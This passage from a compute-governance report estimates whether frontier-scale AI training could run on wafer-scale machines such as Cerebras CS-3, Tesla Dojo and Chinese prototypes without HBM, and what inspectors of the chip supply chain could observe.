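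The first wafers in the pipeline would also run short of memory. By Hall and colleagues' formula, the first of 384 stages has to store activations for 767 pieces, because that many enter before the first one comes back. Storing only the inputs would still take 57 GB, more than twice the space available. The wafer could move these inputs to outside DRAM, since the link has capacity left.

Recomputation and idle time both increase the number of machines needed. To finish in 100 days with 18,500 CS-3s, the wafers would have to run at almost 70% of their peak whenever they had work. If they ran at 40%, the operator would need about 32,000 CS-3s.

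The link becomes a problem again for a mixture-of-experts model. If the model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, each copy needs eight times as many wafers, and each wafer does an eighth of the arithmetic per token, which takes 0.6 microseconds at 40% utilisation. If every token passed through every wafer, each wafer would take about 1 microsecond per token to receive the activations and later the gradients. Utilisation could then be no higher than 26%, even without idle time.

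More memory per wafer would shorten the pipeline. With the Cerebras CS-6's stacked DRAM, a copy of the dense model might fit on about 18 wafers, if half of each wafer's estimated 920 GB went to weights and gradients.

### Training methods for slow links

Some training methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, require less communication between groups of machines. In DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. This would make the batch problem easier, because each group adjusts its copy using only its own tokens. Eight groups of about 2,300 CS-3s would each have a batch of 64 million tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's. DiLoCo would not reduce the traffic between a wafer and the memory unit that streams its weights.

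The copies drift apart between averages, so the model may learn less from each token than one trained in a single group. It is hard to predict how much less for a run of this size. Each group would also need its own copy of the training state, about 40 TB at Cerebras's 20 bytes per parameter, but ordinary DRAM and flash can hold it.

Sending weights and gradients as 8-bit numbers would also help, by halving the minimum batch, even if the wafer expanded the numbers to 16 bits on arrival. The lower precision usually causes fewer problems for weights than for gradients, which the network has to add up across thousands of machines.

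Epoch AI puts the economic limit for a training run at about nine months. Spreading the work over 270 days would also reduce both the number of wafers and the minimum batch by a factor of 2.7.

### Which limits bind

Software is the hardest limit to quantify. In his 2023 slides, Lie claimed near-linear speed gains up to 192 CS-2s, but the largest known training run on these machines used 64. SwarmX would have to grow from three levels of branching for 64 machines to eight for 18,500. If each wafer failed once in five years, the cluster would also lose about ten a day. In a pipeline, each failure would stop the other 383 wafers in its copy of the model until a spare took over.

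| Limit | Weight streaming | Weights kept on the wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 18,500 CS-3s at 40% utilisation | About 32,000 CS-3s if they run at 40% while busy |
| Memory | Enough, with recomputation and outside DRAM | 384 wafers per copy, and the first ones need outside DRAM |
| Off-wafer bandwidth | Binds, because it sets the minimum batch | Enough for a dense model; binds for a mixture of experts |
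| Batch size | Binds, at eight times DeepSeek-V3's batch | Usable, if the software splits texts into short pieces |
| Software | Used for training on up to 64 CS-2s | Used for inference, but untested for training at this size |

The next table shows how the weight-streaming result changes with each assumption. Unless otherwise noted, each row is for a dense model trained with 10²⁷ operations on CS-3s over 100 days, with 40% utilisation and 16-bit traffic.

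| Change | Wafers | Minimum batch (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,500 | 510 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as for Grok 4 | 9,300 | 260 million |
| CS-4 | 9,300 | 260 million |
| 7% utilisation | 106,000 | 510 million |
| 270 days | 6,900 | 190 million |
| 32-bit gradients | 18,500 | 770 million |
| 8-bit weights and gradients | 18,500 | 260 million |
| Eight times as many total as active parameters | 18,500 | 4.1 billion |
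| CS-4, 270 days and 8-bit traffic together | 3,400 | 48 million |
| 10²⁴ operations | 19 | 0.5 million |

Weight streaming could train a dense frontier model with a batch size that developers already use, if the run used CS-4s and 8-bit traffic and lasted nine months. A mixture of experts at the same ratio of eight would still need about 380 million tokens per batch.

None of these obstacles is serious for a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Nineteen CS-3s could complete such a run in 100 days at 40% utilisation. At 7% utilisation, it would take about 106 CS-3s to finish in the same time. The batch would be smaller than GPT-3's.

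## Tesla's Dojo and TSMC's system-on-wafer

Slow links are the main obstacle to a frontier training run on Cerebras machines, and they are hard to speed up because the wafer's fields are identical. Tesla avoided this problem in Dojo, the supercomputer it designed to train its driving software, by building a wafer-sized processor from separate dies. Some dies do arithmetic and others only handle connections.

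TSMC assembles Tesla's Dojo processors with InFO-SoW, its system-on-wafer packaging, which needs no interposer. But Tesla still had to add stacked memory (HBM) to Dojo, and its current plans for the machine rely on HBM more heavily.

### How TSMC builds a system-on-wafer

InFO stands for integrated fan-out. SemiWiki describes it as a chip-first process, meaning that the dies go into the package before the wiring exists. For a system-on-wafer, the work goes roughly as follows:

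1. A chip factory makes the dies on ordinary wafers, tests them, saws the wafers apart and keeps the known good dies.
2. A machine places the good dies on a carrier wafer. TSMC fills the gaps with dummy pieces to keep the surface uniform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*.
3. An epoxy compound flows around the dies and hardens, which produces a new wafer with the dies embedded in it.
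4. Lithography and plating tools build layers of copper wiring and insulation over the dies. The wires connect each die to its neighbours and to the outside.
5. Power modules and connectors go on the wiring side, and a cold plate goes on the other.

The copper layers replace the interposer, so TSMC doesn't have to make a separate silicon wafer with through-silicon vias or join the dies to it with microscopic bumps. TSMC still needs machines that can place dies accurately across a whole wafer, as well as moulding, lithography and plating equipment.

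Other companies have similar tools. In Chip Scale Review (2022), the Taiwanese packaging company SPIL describes a fan-out module that connects three processor dies over 2,000 mm², with wires as fine as 2 µm and no silicon interposer. A Dojo package contains about eight times as much processor silicon, so the module does not show that SPIL could build one.

*TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) compares InFO-SoW with an ordinary multi-chip package. InFO-SoW's wires are 5 µm wide instead of 10 µm, so twice as many fit side by side. Its power supply path has only 3% of the impedance, because the current does not cross a substrate and a circuit board. TSMC's trial version dissipated 7,000 watts and stayed below 90 °C. Tesla's version would have to handle about twice that power.

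### The Dojo tile

Tesla calls its package a training tile. Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma presented the design in *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* at the 2022 Hot Chips conference. Each tile has 25 D1 dies in a five-by-five array, plus 40 small dies that handle the tile's outside connections. TSMC makes the D1 on its 7 nm process. Each D1 has 354 small processors with 1.25 MB of SRAM apiece, or about 440 MB per die.

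The Cerebras CS-2 also uses a 7 nm chip, so the two make a fair comparison.

| | Dojo tile | CS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | 16,125 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Dense petaflops (16-bit) | 9 | 7.5 |
| SRAM | 11 GB | 40 GB |
| Incoming data | 4.5 TB/s through each of four edges | 0.15 TB/s in total |
| Power | 15 kW | 23 kW |

Tesla's tile does more arithmetic than the CS-2 with about a third of the silicon, but it has only 1.2 GB of SRAM per petaflop, compared with 5.3 GB for the CS-2. A single edge of the tile can receive data 30 times as fast as the whole CS-2. The power figures are less comparable because the CS-2's figure covers a complete machine.

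Tesla could use fairly coarse wiring because it sends data over a small number of very fast channels. Each edge of a D1 has 144 channels, each running at 112 gigabits per second, for a total of 2 TB/s per edge. If every channel uses two wires in each direction, an edge about 25 mm long needs one wire every 44 µm. A stack of HBM3E has more than a thousand wires along an edge less than half as long. TSMC makes such dense connections with silicon bridges, which have wires 0.4 µm wide.

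Fast channels use a lot of power. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo* (August 2021) attributes about 10 kW of the tile's 15 kW to the 25 dies, and the rest to power conversion, outside connections and wiring. The tile needs 18,000 amperes, delivered vertically as on the Cerebras wafer. Tesla solders the voltage regulators directly onto the package.

### What the interface cards hold

The D1 has no connection for outside memory, so Tesla placed cards along the edges of the machine, each with a second custom chip called the Dojo Interface Processor. Each card has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth of 800 GB/s, according to *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training* (Chang, Kurian and colleagues), Tesla's other presentation at Hot Chips 2022. Five cards serve one tile edge, for a total of 160 GB.

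Dojo therefore used stacked memory, though it avoided an interposer beside its main processors. Its interface processor probably sits on an interposer or a similar part, because HBM needs very dense wiring to the chip that controls it. Tesla's slides don't show how it packaged the interface processor.

Tesla's full system, the ExaPOD, was to have 120 tiles, according to ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34*. Chang and colleagues list its memory as 1.3 TB of SRAM and 13 TB of HBM, which would take about 400 cards. At 16 bytes per parameter, the SRAM could hold the training state of about 80 billion parameters, and the HBM could hold the training state of about 800 billion.

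This is little HBM for a machine of that speed. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB and delivers about 1 dense petaflop, so H100s with the same total speed would have about 87 TB, nearly seven times as much. An inspector who tracked HBM would have seen some going to Tesla but would have badly underestimated the computing power it supported.

Tesla's software did most of its work in SRAM, in a way that resembles weight streaming. The machine stored a single copy of the weights, divided among the tiles. Shortly before it needed a layer, it copied that layer's weights to all the tiles that would use them, then discarded the copies afterwards. While the tiles computed one layer, the network distributed the next layer's weights. For some layers, each tile held all of the layer's weights and worked on its own share of the examples. For others, two tiles split the weights and added up their partial results.

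An earlier version of Dojo had no interface cards. It used only 4% of its arithmetic capacity because the D1s were short of data, according to XPU.pub's *Tesla Dojo Loses Mojo*. Byrne's *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* also reports that Tesla at first couldn't move data fast enough.

The 4% figure shows that the D1s needed a faster supply of data, but it doesn't prove that a wafer-scale machine needs HBM, because the cards changed several things at once. They put memory next to the tiles, gave that memory a 900 GB/s link, and added an Ethernet network that let data take shortcuts across the machine. Tesla also trains on video, which takes a lot of work to decode, and Chang and colleagues show one model whose data a single host server could not prepare fast enough.

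### Defects in a tile of tested dies

Tesla builds each tile from dies that have passed testing, whereas Cerebras leaves its wafer uncut and repairs it with spare cores. At 0.001 faults per mm², the density used earlier for TSMC's 5 nm process, a 645 mm² D1 die has a 52% chance of having no faults. Without testing, the 25 dies in a tile would have an average of 16 faults between them, and the chance that all 25 were perfect would be about 1 in 10 million. With testing, TSMC would have to make about 48 dies to find 25 perfect ones.

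Tesla may also accept some imperfect dies. Talpes and colleagues say software avoids dead processors, as long as all the routers on the die work. Chang and colleagues say Tesla builds tiles from "fully functional dies", but they also mention harvesting, which usually means using dies with some parts switched off. Each D1 processor takes up about 1.8 mm², around 36 times the area of a Cerebras core, so a dead one wastes more silicon. Rejecting the whole die over a single fault would waste 645 mm².

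A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of this size. If 42 are perfect, they are enough for 1.7 tiles, or about 15 petaflops per wafer, twice what Cerebras gets from a 7 nm wafer. On a poor process with 0.005 faults per mm², only 4% of the dies would be perfect and one tile would need about eight wafers, so Cerebras would get more computing power per wafer. The tile's manufacturer would then have to accept dies with dead processors or design smaller dies.

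Assembly adds a risk that Cerebras does not face, because a mistake can spoil a tile full of good dies. Let p be the chance that TSMC places and connects one die correctly, and w the chance that the wiring has no fatal fault. If the tile needs all 65 of its dies, the share of tiles that work is

Y = p⁶⁵ × w.

TSMC hasn't published either number for InFO-SoW. If p is 99.9% and w is 95%, then

Y = 0.999⁶⁵ × 0.95 ≈ 0.89.

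Out of every 100 tiles, 11 would fail, wasting 275 good D1s. Each working tile would use about 28 good dies, or 54 dies in total, including those that failed their first test. A small change in p makes a large difference, and at 99% fewer than half of the tiles would work.

TSMC's results with CoWoS suggest that the higher figure is more realistic. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) reports yields above 98% for packages 5.5 times the reticle limit. XPU.pub describes the Dojo tile as about 200 mm across, which would give it roughly 8.5 times the area of such a package. If losses grow with area, the yield would be 0.98^8.5, or 84%.

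In a chip-last process such as CoWoS, the manufacturer can test the wiring before attaching any dies. With InFO, the good dies are already in the package when TSMC builds the wiring, so a wiring fault puts all of them at risk.

Some faulty tiles may still be usable. Each D1 has a programmable routing table, and Talpes and colleagues say that traffic can go around a dead die. A tile with one dead D1 would lose 4% of its processors, and software would have to handle the gap in the mesh. The 89% figure is therefore too low if Tesla accepts such tiles.

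### From production to cancellation

When Tesla presented Dojo in August 2021, it had one tile running in a laboratory and planned a full system for 2022. It claimed four times the performance of Nvidia GPUs for the same money. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*, published a few days later, warned that the machine had too little memory and extremely expensive packaging, and noted that Tesla admitted it had not solved the software problem.

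*Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) reports that Tesla missed its 2022 target because of problems with the chips and the system. Power was one difficulty, and XPU.pub reports that switching on a prototype tripped a circuit breaker for the city.

Production began in July 2023. Tesla planned to have 100 exaflops by the end of 2024, according to Byrne. That would have taken about 11,000 tiles. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Dojo a long shot and said the company would keep buying Nvidia GPUs.

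In April 2024 TSMC announced that Dojo's system-on-wafer was in mass production, but which version it meant is unclear. UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers* refers to Tesla's next-generation tile, but XPU.pub says the second version did not enter production until July 2025. Either way, Tesla installed few machines.

Musk ended the project in August 2025. Tesla disbanded the team after its leader, Peter Bannon, left, and cancelled the second and third versions.

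### Technical and commercial reasons

Musk's stated reason was that it made no sense for Tesla to spend resources scaling "two quite different AI chip designs" when the AI5 and AI6 chips it was developing for cars and robots would also be fairly good at training. He also called the second Dojo an evolutionary dead end, according to TechNews (2026).

Dojo's small production volume supports the commercial explanation. The first ExaPOD needed only 3,000 D1 dies, or about 70 wafers at the yield estimated above. Tesla had to spread the cost of two custom chips, a new package, special connectors and its own network protocol over so few dies. A chip that also goes into cars has a much larger market, and Tesla could buy GPUs in the meantime.

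The technical problems made the commercial ones worse. The interface processor and its cards, for example, added cost and delay. Patel and Kostovic also argued that Dojo suited the image networks Tesla used in 2023 but not language models, which need more memory bandwidth. This limited Tesla's uses for Dojo as AI development moved towards language models.

No published account gives the wafer-sized package as the reason for the cancellation. Tesla and TSMC got the package into production, and according to XPU.pub, a second or third version could have been a cleaner design. The cancelled machine had HBM, so its cancellation is not evidence against training without HBM.

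### Dojo 3

Musk restarted the project in January 2026, saying the AI5 design was in good shape. He described the new chip, Dojo 3, as a processor for computing in space, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Reboots Tesla’s Dojo Chip With Shift to Space-Based AI*.

In November, Tesla published further plans for Dojo 3, which will drop the SRAM-centred design and use several smaller dies with stacked HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) adds that the package will combine 2.5D and 3D integration. 2.5D packages place dies side by side on an interposer or similar dense wiring, and 3D packages stack them. Dojo 3 would then need the same kinds of parts as an Nvidia GPU. Tesla has not disclosed Dojo 3's memory size, manufacturing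 process or release date.

The change suggests that Tesla regards the lack of memory beside the D1 as a mistake, although the other requirements of a chip meant for space could also explain the change. The plan may change again. Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design left in July 2026 to run packaging and system hardware at DensityAI, a start-up founded by former Dojo engineers, according to DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026).

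### TSMC adds HBM to the wafer

TSMC's own plans for wafer-sized packages have also moved toward stacking. In April 2024 it announced CoW-SoW, planned for 2027, which would stack HBM4 or more logic on top of a system-on-wafer. *TSMC's System-on-Wafer Platform Goes 3D* (Shilov, 2024) explains that on-chip memory alone might not be enough for the next generation of AI models.

TSMC then announced SoW-X, the CoWoS-based package, and promised that it would have 40 times the computing power of its 2025 CoWoS packages. SoW-X has since slipped from 2027 to 2029. TSMC's April 2026 announcement, which gives the new date, does not mention CoW-SoW. The version without HBM, now called SoW-P, has been in production since 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

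SoW-X will be more than 40 times the reticle limit and have room for 16 CoWoS modules and up to 64 HBM stacks. With 36 GB stacks like those on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, it would hold 2.3 TB, which is about 52 times as much as a WSE-3 and enough for all of Kimi K3's weights. Stacks will probably be larger by 2029.

TSMC has not explained the two-year delay. Customers may feel less urgency because ordinary CoWoS packages are also growing quickly. TSMC expects to offer them with up to 24 HBM stacks by 2029. A failed SoW-X would also be very expensive, since it could ruin 64 HBM stacks and dozens of processor dies.

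Inspectors at the memory and packaging suppliers would notice SoW-X but could miss SoW-P. Tesla is the only customer known to have put SoW-P into production.

### A system-on-wafer with ordinary DRAM

Tesla, TSMC and Cerebras all plan to bring more DRAM close to the processor, which suggests that SRAM alone is a poor choice for a commercial AI machine. But someone trying to avoid inspectors would accept a less efficient machine. The fast connections at Dojo's edges would also help with the main weakness of Cerebras's design.

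Suppose that the earlier run of 10²⁷ operations used Dojo tiles instead of CS-3s and streamed the weights from ordinary DRAM. At 40% utilisation it would need about 32,000 tiles to finish in 100 days. If every tile received weights through one edge at 4.5 TB/s, the minimum batch would be

(2/3) × 1.16 × 10²⁰ / (4.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 million tokens.

That is a thirtieth of what the CS-3s needed and well below DeepSeek-V3's largest batch. A mixture-of-experts model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones would need about 140 million, which is high but much closer to current practice than the 4.1 billion it would need on CS-3s.

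The tile's 11 GB of SRAM would probably be enough. Each tile would work on about 540 tokens at a time, and storing their inputs to every layer of the 2-trillion-parameter model would take 5 GB. The software would have to process each layer's weights in small pieces, because a whole layer takes up 31 GB.

Ordinary DRAM could also keep up. All the tiles need the same weights, so the memory can send them once and each tile can pass them to the next. The optimizer needs more bandwidth because it reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter in every step, or 56 TB in total. With the smallest batch, a step would last 1.8 seconds, so the optimizer would need about 32 TB/s, which roughly a hundred servers with standard DRAM could supply. A larger batch would require fewer servers.

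Nobody has built a machine with 32,000 tiles. Tesla's largest planned system had 120, and Talpes and colleagues advised programmers to keep most traffic local because long routes tie up so much of the network. In the larger mesh, weights would have to cross hundreds of tiles, and a single failure could cut off the tiles behind it. The builder would also need a factory that could assemble 32,000 wafer-sized packages and a supply of the fast connection circuits, which Tesla licensed from another company.

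## Chinese wafer-scale prototypes

American controls on HBM and packaging equipment give China an unusually strong reason to build AI machines without stacked memory or interposers. Chinese researchers have published many wafer-scale designs. But no Chinese team has reported training a large language model on wafer-scale hardware, and the most detailed Chinese design for training relies on HBM.

### Working hardware

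The Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its partners have built a small prototype of Yingtianhu (映天湖), described in *Yingtian-Lake* (Dong, Yin et al., 2025). A wafer-sized interposer carries separate computing modules, which share a standard connection so that the builder can mix different types. The network between them can change its layout within seconds and route data around a failed module.

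The prototype has 16 modules. TSMC made it on a 28 nm process, several generations behind the 7 nm process that Cerebras used for the CS-2. The team tested it on linear algebra and deep learning inference. The type of memory and the largest model it ran are unclear. The paper's Chinese abstract reports 1.45 times the throughput on linear algebra and a 1.78-fold improvement in inference latency. The English abstract gives the same two numbers as gains in energy efficiency.

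Dong and colleagues put a whole wafer's performance in the petaflop range. If this means one petaflop of dense 16-bit arithmetic, about the same as an H100, the frontier run of 10²⁷ operations would need 289,000 such wafers running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would need only 289, and many more factories can make 28 nm wafers than 7 nm ones.

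The Chinese Academy of Sciences had already tried a similar approach in its Big Chip project. According to TrendForce's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Designs 256-Core Processor* (2024), a team there designed a 256-core processor from 16 small dies and planned a version with 1,600 cores.

A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing has developed a 12-inch (300 mm) wafer-scale prototype with the Chinese chip company Tsingmicro. Its process node, memory and largest model are unclear. The group's most detailed training results come from simulations.

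### A simulated machine for training

The Tsinghua group presented several wafer-scale papers at ISCA, a computer architecture conference, in June 2025. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming a Data Center into One Cabinet*, explored a wafer's computing and hardware architecture together. Other papers covered serving language models and the layout of the on-wafer network. The field is active, and *MOCAP* (2026), a study of inference on wafer-scale chips, cites at least seven wafer-scale papers by overlapping groups of authors.

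Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WATOS*, looked for the best combination of wafer design and training method. They simulated a system-on-wafer with 48 to 64 dies in a 198 mm square and HBM beside every die. The processors have cores like those in Tesla's Dojo, and they assumed TSMC would make the processors at 7 nm.

More memory on such a wafer leaves less room for processors, so the group compared versions with 48 to 96 GB of HBM per die. The best overall had 56 dies with 70 GB each, for a total of 3.9 TB of HBM and 39.6 petaflops. That is about 99 GB per petaflop, compared with about 80 for an H100, so a country short of HBM would not need less of it for the same computing power if it built this machine.

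The speed of 708 teraflops per die may also be optimistic, since it is about twice what Tesla's D1 gets from nearly the same area at 7 nm.

The largest model in the simulations was DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and ran on four wafers. In simulations of smaller models, one wafer had 1.9 times the throughput of eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs with about the same total computing power. But the group simulated the GPUs with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth to match the wafer's dies, whereas the real GPUs have 8 TB/s.

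Wang and colleagues also tested moving data to the host computer's memory instead of recomputing activations. Training took 2.2 times as long on average, and they concluded that such offloading is impractical on a wafer. Their link to the host carries only 160 GB/s, so the wafer would have to perform about 250,000 operations for every byte it receives, more than twice the CS-3's 104,000. The result is evidence against pairing a fast wafer with a slow link, but it does not rule out ordinary DRAM behind faster links, such as those on Dojo's edges.

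On the Tsinghua wafer, the first dies in the pipeline store some of their activations in the memory of later dies, which have space to spare. This works because neighbouring dies exchange data at terabytes per second. The method would also help in the earlier pipeline calculation, where the first wafers ran out of room for activations.

### Inference in SRAM alone

Ouroboros, another design from the Institute of Computing Technology, is closer to Cerebras's approach. *Ouroboros* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an uncut wafer with 54 GB of SRAM, no DRAM, and wiring that crosses the borders between its 63 exposure fields. The team has not built it, and the results come from a simulator based on an academic model of a 7 nm process.

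The CS-2's wafer, also at 7 nm, has only 40 GB. Ouroboros fits more because it does the arithmetic inside the memory. An ordinary processor reads weights from SRAM and carries them to separate arithmetic circuits. In Ouroboros, small adders sit within each memory array, and activations enter the array one bit at a time. Only one row in 32 is active at any moment, so 32 rows can share arithmetic circuits. Sharing circuits slows the arithmetic but leaves more of the wafer for storage.

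The largest model, LLaMA-65B, needed two wafers because its 65 billion weights alone take up 65 GB at the design's 8 bits per weight. At that precision, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill more than 50 wafers.

On models with 13 billion parameters, Ouroboros averaged 5.4 times the throughput of the comparison systems. With 32 billion, the gain fell to 2.8 times because the weights left too little room to hold KV caches for enough requests to keep the pipeline full. The comparison systems included Nvidia's A100 and the CS-2's wafer, both several years old.

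Liu and colleagues found that moving 64 simulated dies from a conventional network onto one wafer raised throughput by only 15%, a small part of the total gain. Computing inside the memory and better scheduling accounted for most of the rest.

Ouroboros would be poorly suited to training. Its memory arrays cannot compute while the chip is writing to them, and training rewrites every weight at every step. It also calculates with 8-bit integers, and training usually needs more precision. At 16 bytes per parameter, its 54 GB of memory would hold the training state of only 3.4 billion parameters.

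| Design | Status | Process | Memory | Largest model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yingtianhu | Prototype with 16 modules | TSMC 28 nm | Unclear | Unclear | Scientific computing and inference |
| Tsinghua and Tsingmicro | 12-inch prototype | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tsinghua's WATOS design | Simulated | TSMC 7 nm, assumed | HBM beside the dies | 671 billion parameters, four wafers | Training |
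| Ouroboros | Simulated | Academic 7 nm model | 54 GB of SRAM | 65 billion parameters, two wafers | Inference |

### What the researchers give as their motive

The papers give technical reasons for building wafer-scale chips. Wang and colleagues cite the slowing of Moore's law, the limited size of the photomask and the high bandwidth between dies on a wafer. Liu and colleagues want to reduce the energy that computers use to move data between levels of memory. *Theseus* (2024), which presents a method from Tsinghua and the University of Science and Technology of China for comparing wafer designs, cites the gap between the demands of language models and the pace of chip improvement. *DarwinWafer* (2025), which presents a chip that imitates networks of neurons, cites the slow connections between separately packaged chips on a circuit board.

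Press coverage gives more prominence to sanctions. Zhang's South China Morning Post article *'Big Chip'* describes the project as a way to get around American sanctions. The Next Platform instead attributes the interest in large chips to the reticle limit, which affects chipmakers everywhere.

These motives are compatible. A chip's transistor count is its transistor density times its area, so a country that cannot buy the machines to make smaller transistors can still fit more of them on a larger chip. Researchers who publish at international conferences may also prefer not to discuss sanctions. Chinese government programmes helped fund both WATOS and Ouroboros, but this does not show why the government supported them.

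The choice of memory is better evidence of the Tsinghua group's aims. Its best wafer has 3.9 TB of HBM, so doing without HBM was probably not the main aim.

### What a domestic machine would need

A Chinese version of the CS-2 would need logic wafers at about 7 nm. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls SMIC China's only foundry for 7 nm-class chips. None of the designs above shows that SMIC could make a wafer-scale machine, since TSMC made the Yingtianhu prototype, the Tsinghua group assumed a TSMC process, and Liu and colleagues took their defect density from a report on TSMC.

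SMIC's transistors also waste more energy. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a dismantled phone processor made with SMIC's N+3 process. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still significantly less efficient than foreign competitors' chips. An uncut wafer is already hard to cool (the CS-2 draws 23 kW), and less efficient transistors would add more heat. A Chinese maker might therefore have to run its wafers at a lower clock speed and build more of them.

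SMIC would then have to wire the exposure fields together, as TSMC does for Cerebras. These wires can be much coarser than the transistors, so SMIC probably has lithography machines that can print them. It would still have to align the fields accurately and change its normal production steps to run these wires across the scribe lines.

A wafer-sized package would avoid this step and let the maker discard bad dies. An interposer also needs only coarse wiring, which an older factory can print. But the packaging company would have to place dozens of dies without a serious mistake, using equipment that the United States restricts. The Yingtianhu prototype shows that a Chinese team can design such a system with 16 modules, but a machine for frontier models would have far more power and data passing through its package.

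Power and cooling would take further work. A Chinese maker would need its own versions of the American-made power modules and the flexible connector that Cerebras uses. In the Tsinghua simulations, nearly square dies smaller than 400 mm² performed best, but they concentrate so much heat that designers currently prefer larger ones.

Ouroboros might be easier to cool. All the memory arrays on its wafer would draw about 6.6 kW if they worked at once, based on the power that Liu and colleagues give for each array. The network, buffers and other circuits would add to this.

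### How many advanced wafers China can spare

In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Fifteen companies compete for that capacity. James reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the latest quarter and that the company was raising prices. A large order for wafer-scale chips would therefore leave fewer wafers for other AI chips.

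SMIC does not report its 7 nm output separately, and its revenue gives only a loose upper limit. James puts that revenue at about $3 billion for the quarter. If SMIC sold only 7 nm wafers, at $10,000 each (half the estimated price of TSMC's 5 nm wafers), it would have made 300,000 of them, or 100,000 a month. The real figure must be far lower, because SMIC also sells many older chips.

The CS-2 is the best guide to what a 7 nm wafer could do. The frontier run would need 38,600 CS-2s at 40% utilisation, or about 221,000 at the 7% that CS-2s reached on the 7B Jais 3 model. The table shows how long SMIC would take to make that many wafers if it made nothing else at 7 nm. The monthly outputs in the table are examples, not estimates.

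| 7 nm wafers per month | Time to make 38,600 wafers | Time to make 221,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9 months | 22 months |
| 20,000 | 1.9 months | 11 months |
| 50,000 | 0.8 months | 4.4 months |

At 40% utilisation, a government that controlled SMIC's production could probably collect enough wafers for the run within a year, though this would leave fewer for its other chip companies. The run would be infeasible at 7% unless SMIC's output were near the top of this range. Feasibility therefore depends as much on software, which affects utilisation, as on how many wafers SMIC can produce.

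### Scarce memory and scarce wafers

The argument for wafer-scale machines in China is that they replace stacked memory, which the country struggles to obtain, with parts it can make. Weight streaming needs only ordinary DRAM and flash outside the wafer, and the Chinese company CXMT already makes DRAM. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 32 TB, which is a small order for a memory factory. A government might also accept the 890 MW that 38,600 CS-2s would draw, even if a commercial operator would not.

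Uncut wafers also tolerate poor yield, which could matter at SMIC. The D1 is a useful comparison because TSMC makes it at 7 nm too. A wafer has room for about 80 of them, each delivering 0.36 petaflops. If the maker throws away every die with a fault, a wafer delivers

80 × 0.36 × e^(−645D) petaflops,

where D is the number of faults per square millimetre. This equals the CS-2's 7.5 petaflops at a density of about 0.002. At 0.005, the separate dies deliver only 1.1 petaflops per wafer, and the frontier run would take about 250,000 wafers.

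But a maker with poor yield can instead sell dies with some cores switched off, as Nvidia does, or make smaller dies. At 0.005 faults per mm², 61% of 100 mm² dies would have no faults. Poor yield therefore favours uncut wafers only if the maker can't repair its dies and can't package many small ones together. The packaging restrictions China faces make it more likely, though not certain, that its makers can't package small dies this way.

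The argument against wafer-scale chips is that wafers are also scarce. On a reasonably good process, a wafer used as a single chip delivers less computing power than the same wafer cut into ordinary processors. If SMIC's capacity is the tighter limit, as Liang and Li's commentary suggests, wafer-scale chips would leave China with less computing power overall.

China's shortage of HBM may also be less severe than it appears, at least for a single run. The 289,000 H100s needed for the frontier run have five HBM stacks each, or about 1.4 million in total. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips before the 2024 controls. If those were complete stacks, they would be enough for almost five such runs, though manufacturers have probably used many of them by now. CXMT's own HBM would further weaken the case for wafer-scale machines.

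No Chinese wafer-scale system has reached commercial use, even though Cerebras had been selling its machines for years when the controls on HBM took effect. This suggests that Chinese companies have so far considered ordinary accelerators a better use of their wafers. It is only weak evidence about what a government could do, since companies need products soon and must make money from them.

The shortage of wafers hardly matters for a smaller run. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 39 wafers like the CS-2's at 40% utilisation, or about 221 at 7%. Even if SMIC made only 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, 221 wafers would be about 2% of one month's output. The developer would still have to pay for the stitching, power supply, cooling and software, and about 300 H100s could complete the same run in the same time. It would have little reason to choose wafer-scale chips unless inspectors were already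 watching the GPUs.

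## What a verifier could observe

Checks on HBM and CoWoS would miss a machine like the CS-3, but its wafer still comes from an advanced chip factory, and it needs power, cooling and assembly that few other products use. The table compares four designs at each stage of the supply chain. The uncut wafer is Cerebras's WSE-3, the system-on-wafer without HBM is Tesla's Dojo tile, and the one with HBM is TSMC's planned SoW-X.

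| Stage | GPU with HBM | Uncut wafer | System-on-wafer without HBM | System-on-wafer with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Up to 72 large dies from each | One device from each | About 1.7 tiles from each | Dozens of dies in each package |
| Masks | Ordinary set | Wiring across field borders; new upper-layer masks for each batch | Ordinary set for each type of die | Ordinary sets, plus masks for the package wiring |
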